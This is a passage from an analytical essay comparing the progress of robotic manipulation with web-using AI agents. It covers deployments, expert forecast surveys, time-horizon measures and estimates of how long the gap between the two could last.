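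A buyer also can't tell from a success rate whether the robot can be left alone. One that folds 95 shirts out of 100 could work unattended if it puts the other five aside, but not if it jams on the first failure. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of robot-learning methods by the work that remains on a new robot and placed none under safety and recovery, which fits their complaint that the subject gets too little attention.

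In the BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots*, a reporter watched Tangible AI's Eggie hang up a jacket, strip a bed and wipe up a spill, very slowly. 1X's NEO fetched a drink and watered plants, spilling once. It also tidied away dishes, but it struggled to grip the cupboard handles and needed the reporter's help, even though it was in 1X's own test kitchen, where the handles should have been familiar.

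### Which verdicts have changed since February

Laundry is the strongest candidate for a higher level. Robots now fold it for paying customers in at least two laundries, which fits the definition of a pilot deployment if the verdict covers simple items and allows some human help. Rivière and Denain kept it at "validated in lab" because no robot had gone into commercial use with the full range of ordinary clothing, and neither laundry clearly meets that condition. The amount of real work the robots do has changed more than the variety of things they can fold.

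Robots still do picking in production, and Amazon is expanding their use. The company has more than a million robots, but most move goods around and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp things, according to Huxiu. Amazon expects to more than double that number of arms in 2026. The use of Vulcan as the main example is the weaker part of the February verdict.

The other verdicts look about right. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which came out after the assessment, can do some tasks that nobody trained it on. The company calls this an "early but meaningful step", quoted in OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*. Generalist AI's 99 percent success rates came on packing and servicing jobs that its robots had practised, so they are better evidence about factory work than about kitchen work. Astra failed with plugs and charred an egg, so its results don't justify raising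 the verdicts on cable insertion or cooking.

Robots also still struggle with long jobs. According to Understanding AI, even the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people several minutes at most, while many workers spend hours on a single job, such as rebuilding an engine.

### Controlled or forgiving

Rivière and Denain explain the pattern by saying that autonomy works where the environment is "controlled or forgiving". An environment is controlled if somebody can decide in advance what the robot will meet, and a task is forgiving if small errors don't matter or the robot can try again. Moving around is more forgiving than grasping, since a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course but can't grasp a glass with the same error.

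Vulcan benefits from a restricted task and from failures that usually do little harm. A person removes liquids before they reach the robot, and software chooses the combinations of item and compartment that look easiest. In about two-thirds of failed stows, the item is still safely in the gripper. Towel folding is similar, since the robot handles one kind of item on one table and a mistake leaves at worst a crumpled towel.

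The distinction also helps explain the order of the household tasks. A bedroom is not a controlled setting, but tidying it is fairly forgiving, because dropping a sock does no damage. Cleaning a kitchen is harder because glasses can break and several stages all have to succeed. Cooking is harder still, because kitchens differ and a robot that turns off the heat too late can't reverse the overcooking.

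Controlling the conditions a robot works in usually costs money, which is why it suits warehouses. Amazon can spread the cost of a special hook and a foam disc over millions of stows. A household fills its kettle a few times a day and will not rebuild the kitchen to make that easier for a robot, so the robot has to cope with whatever tap is there.

This is also why the expected order fails for some narrow skills. Robin began work at a warehouse in Florida in 2022, about three years before OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for using websites. Robots were therefore routinely picking up parcels before people could order a kettle through a web agent. If "manipulation" meant any useful handling by a robot that chooses its own grasps, robotic manipulation would have come first.

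Web agents are still ahead of robots in general skills. A ChatGPT subscriber can send an agent to an online shop that hasn't been prepared for it, and the agent has a reasonable chance of filling the basket correctly. We have no comparable evidence for robots working in unfamiliar kitchens. Price is probably not the main obstacle, at least for early buyers. Rivière and Denain think a robot costing around $20,000 would find a large market if it could do laundry and cleaning with over 90 percent reliability, and 1X already sells its NEO robot for $20,000 or $500 a month.

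## Forecasts, and the case against the expected order

In 2016, AI researchers as a group expected robots to fold laundry before computers could look up facts better than an expert. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers that spring and asked random subsets of them about particular milestones. The table shows when the combined forecast gave each one a 50 percent chance:

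| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 7.2 | 2023 |
| Handle phone banking as well as human operators | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 2026 |
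| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 | 2028 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 |

The forecasts for writing and mathematics were too late. Chatbots could write a respectable school essay by 2023, and in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level on Olympiad problems, which are similar to those in the Putnam competition. The forecast for laundry was too early, since most robots in 2026 still fold ordinary clothes 5 to 10 times more slowly than a person. The survey had no question about operating websites, so it isn't a direct test of the expected order, and only 30 people answered the laundry question. But the respondents underestimated the difficulty of robotic manipulation 28 years after Moravec had warned about that mistake.

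Robots have done better at running than at folding. Understanding AI reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a Beijing competition in 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's record. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds.

Later surveys gave later dates for laundry. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a median estimate of five years from 2019, based on only three responses. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that a well-funded laboratory could make them work within a year if it tried. The combined forecast gave laundry at least a 50 percent chance of becoming feasible within ten years. It put building a payment website from scratch at 2028 or earlier, and wiring a new house at 17 years away.

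That seems to fit the expected order, but the same researchers put routinely proving publishable theorems at 22 years, later than the wiring. When the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, and none of the five most common categories was a manual trade. Goldberg, by contrast, said in a 2025 interview with UC Berkeley News, which The Robot Report republished, that "the blue-collar jobs, the trades, are very safe". The expectation that robots will come last is therefore common but far from universal among AI researchers.

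General forecasts about AI are hard to use here because respondents may or may not have robots in mind. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines being able to automate every occupation until 2116, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that respondents may have included physical manipulation when thinking about occupations but not tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents another panel of experts, who will give forecasts over three years. The institute's definition of artificial general intelligence covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so the panel's dates for it can't be used as forecasts for robots.

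### Predictions about assistants and humanoids

In April 2025, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress. In its version of mid-2025, companies advertise "personal assistants" that can order a burrito and ask the user to confirm the purchase, but few people use them. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged this forecast correct in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to find regular users. An outside review that month had a less favorable title, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025).

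The scenario's numerical forecasts were a harder test than predicting that a new product would be clumsy, and progress on them ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, also expected AI computer use to improve faster than it did. He forecast that the best OSWorld score, then 42.5 percent, would pass 85 percent by the end of 2025. The best systems were at about 73 percent on the corrected benchmark that December and passed 85 percent in 2026.

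Forecasts for robots have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Benjie Holson thought his 15 household challenges of September 2025 would require researchers to push the state of the art, but Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. He released a harder set in January 2026, which included hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them.

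There is also a possible counterexample to Rodney Brooks's rule that a new technology rarely goes from the laboratory to a deployed robot in under ten years. Google published RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, in July 2023, according to a timeline in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (Lambert, 2023). By early 2026, a robot running a model of this type was folding laundry for a business, with human help about 8 percent of the time. Whether that counts as deployed depends on how much human help the definition allows.

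In a 2025 essay, Brooks also argued that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity from the data their makers were collecting, because video of hands leaves out touch. Results so far are mixed. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to turn a key without touch sensors, but GPT-6 Astra, which had no such practice, never managed to insert a plug.

Many of the most informative forecasts are still open:

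| Forecast | Forecaster | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Legged robots start working in homes | 1X | End of 2026 |
| AI can build a payment website from scratch | 2023 survey, even odds | 2028 |
| Robots outshine human surgeons | Elon Musk, 2025 | 2030 |
| Robots fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2023 survey, even odds or better | 2033 |
| No humanoid surgeons or butlers before this date | Goldberg, 2025 | 2035 |
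| No mass-market Tesla robot before this date | Lambert, 2023 | 2038 |
| Robots can wire a new house | 2023 survey, even odds | 2040 |

1X's deadline will pass first, and it may be the hardest to judge as met or missed. Understanding AI expects the first home deployments to be quite limited, with some relying heavily on people steering the robots remotely.

### Robot learning may be about to speed up

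Language models improved slowly for years and then very quickly, and robot models could do the same. The supply of recordings has grown greatly since 2023, and manipulation models still use far less computing power than the largest AI models in other fields, so there is room to scale them up. Robots are also learning new tasks from less data. Skild says its S1 model can learn a task of up to ten minutes from a single video. If robots can learn a task by watching someone do it once, the shortage of robot data matters much less.

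Lambert takes this possibility seriously but doubts that robots will make the same broad leap. He expects more data on a task to bring predictable gains on that task. He argues that a language model gains new abilities by rearranging the same tokens, whereas moving a robot to a new environment is almost like changing the vocabulary. He wrote this in 2023, and π0.7 has since folded a shirt with a pair of arms it hadn't been trained to use for laundry. That weakens his argument, though folding a shirt was not itself a new task. The chief executive of Generalist AI gave Understanding AI a harder example: a robot learns to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip, then has to use a backpack with buckles. It's unclear whether current robots could do this.

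Self-driving cars are a warning against extrapolating from a few good years. In 2015, Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A year later, Ford announced it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins say robotic manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. The comparison may be too pessimistic for jobs such as tidying a bedroom, where a robot can make many mistakes without hurting anyone.

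The most useful evidence would be success rates on tasks and in homes absent from training, measured over several generations of models. Most of the impressive figures so far, including Generalist AI's 99 percent, are for tasks the robots had practised. Robots could catch up quickly if their success on unpractised tasks rises steadily as companies add data, but if only practised tasks improve, they will continue to become available for one job at a time.

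### Language models could do the robotics research

A different argument is that language models will provide the breakthrough that robotics needs. A capable model could plan a robot's work, write its control code, build better simulators and invent better training methods. It could also control the robot directly, as people can after a few hours of practice.

Astra's control of eight unfamiliar kinds of robot is already some evidence for this. It was extremely slow and bad at inserting plugs, but those look like faults a better model could fix.

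Inference Magazine replies that robotics isn't purely an intelligence problem. A researcher can test a better language model entirely inside a computer, but has to test a better robot model on robots. Testing new hardware is slower still. An AI system might suggest a good layout for the sensors in an artificial skin, but somebody has to test whether the skin survives a month of intense use.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If AI can do a share f of the development work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

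S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose that 60 percent of the work on a new robot hand is design and programming, and AI does this ten times faster. Then the overall speedup S is about 2.2, and a ten-year project takes 4.6 years. Even if the design and programming took no time, the project would take four years. The 60 percent is only an illustration, and the dispute is about how large f, the share of the work that AI speeds up, can become. Better simulators would raise f by replacing physical tests, which is why Inference Magazine treats the quality of physics simulation as the crux.

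This argument supports a smaller gap better than it supports a reversed order. A model that can design a robot hand can almost certainly find a kettle under £40 online, so web agents would have the ability first. Improvements that help robots also help web agents, which can use them without waiting for hardware to be built.

To see whether AI is speeding up robotics in this way, one could count the prototypes and physical trials that companies need for each new hand or robot. If those numbers fall sharply as language models improve, f is rising. A large increase in AI-written robot code would be much weaker evidence, because writing code may not be what slows the project down.

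### Web agents could stall

The expected order could also fail because web agents stop short of everyday use. One obstacle is reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original study of time horizons (2025), found that the tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time are about five times shorter than those it completes half the time. The formula for time horizons gives the same result. Going from 50 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of success by 4, and with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the task has to be shorter by

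ln 4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about 5

For 99 percent reliability, the factor is about 200, so a model with a one-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person 18 seconds. Ho makes a similar calculation with a factor of 100, and notes that there is too little data to trust estimates at such extreme success rates.

Ho also points out that models often lack context. They can write a good email, yet people still write their own because the model lacks information about what was said in last week's conversation and what the user wants. A shopping agent has the same problem if it has no information about which brands its user trusts.

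Access and trust could hold web agents back even if they were perfectly reliable. Online shops can block agents, but a household can have a robot use its tap, or a laundry can install a folding robot, without another company's permission. Robots could therefore come into routine paid use in many workplaces while shopping agents remain a novelty, which would reverse the expected order in the strictest sense of "arrive".

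The reliability part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because robots also need to be reliable, and they currently fail more often and make mistakes that are harder to undo. People will also use imperfect agents that save them enough work. AI Futures Project notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025, after its usage grew more than tenfold in three months. But a programming agent mostly works on files that its user already controls, so its success is little evidence of whether shops will admit agents or customers will trust them with a payment card.

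A harder test of ability would help separate these explanations. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of forecasts about that year's agents, includes the task of organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which means agreeing a time, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering suitable food and decorations within a budget. If agents fail, reliability and context are still the problem, but if they can do it well and parents still organise the parties themselves, the problem is access or trust. For shopping, the best evidence would be how many customers use an agent every week and how often they have to correct its orders.

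### Minutes as a measure of difficulty

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, argues that time isn't a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. If that's right, METR's time horizons, which rate every task by how long it takes a person, may not be a sound way to compare web agents with robots.

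Ordering a kettle takes a person several minutes, and filling one takes less than a minute. If time measured difficulty across both fields, robots should have learned to fill kettles before web agents learned to order them. Chess gives a similarly odd result. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu which suggests that a time horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s, when the best chess computers still needed a person to type in the moves.

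Time can also fail as a measure of difficulty within a single field. METR found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation from those scores, the model would get half the questions wrong only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR concluded that a time horizon wasn't meaningful for these questions. Answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps, whereas a longer programming task usually does.

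People who defend time horizons reply that a measure can be useful without a theory behind it. One commenter on the essay compares them to scaling laws, which predict a language model's errors quite well although nobody can fully explain why. METR also found similar growth in several fields with very different horizons, and says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. On this view, knowing that robots have a 30-second horizon would tell us little about how they compare with web agents, but the horizon's doubling time could still be informative.

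That reply works only if longer tasks are reliably harder for robots, and they may not be. A robot can fold towels for hours, and each towel is as easy as the last. Yet it can fail completely at inserting one plug, which takes a person two seconds, because the task requires precise contact.

Researchers could settle this by recording robots' success on individual tasks and how long each task takes a person. METR proposes collecting such data for the simulated tasks in RLBench. It generally considers a time horizon meaningless if the slope b is below 0.25, because doubling a task's length then multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. If the slope for robots is clearly steeper than that in both simulation and real homes, comparing growth rates is reasonable. Otherwise, it would be better to compare success rates, speeds and costs on particular jobs.

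### The order and the size of the gap

People can agree that web agents will come first and still disagree about whether robots will follow in months, years or decades. The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress. Suppose robots' capability, on whatever scale suits it, must double five times before they are useful in an ordinary kitchen. If each doubling takes 4 months, as it roughly has for computer use, they will get there in 20 months. If each takes 20 months, as METR estimated for Tesla's self-driving software, they will need more than eight years. At three years per doubling, they will need 15 years.

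Much of the public argument about robots is of this kind. 1X's promise implies a gap of months, Musk's claim about surgeons implies a few years, and Goldberg expects more than ten years. Understanding AI says that overcoming all the remaining obstacles will take "many years — maybe even decades". They also have different robots in mind. 1X could keep its promise with a slow machine that often needs help from a remote operator, and Goldberg could still be right about butlers.

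Faster robot learning and AI-assisted research are mainly reasons to doubt the long estimates for robotic manipulation. Either could reverse the order in ability only if robots overtook web agents, which are also improving quickly. Websites that block agents and customers who distrust them are more likely to reverse the order, but only in everyday use.

For many decisions, the length of time between the arrival of web agents and robotic manipulation matters more than which comes first. An apprentice electrician would plan differently if robots could wire houses in 2030 than if they could do it in 2050, even if web agents came first in both cases.
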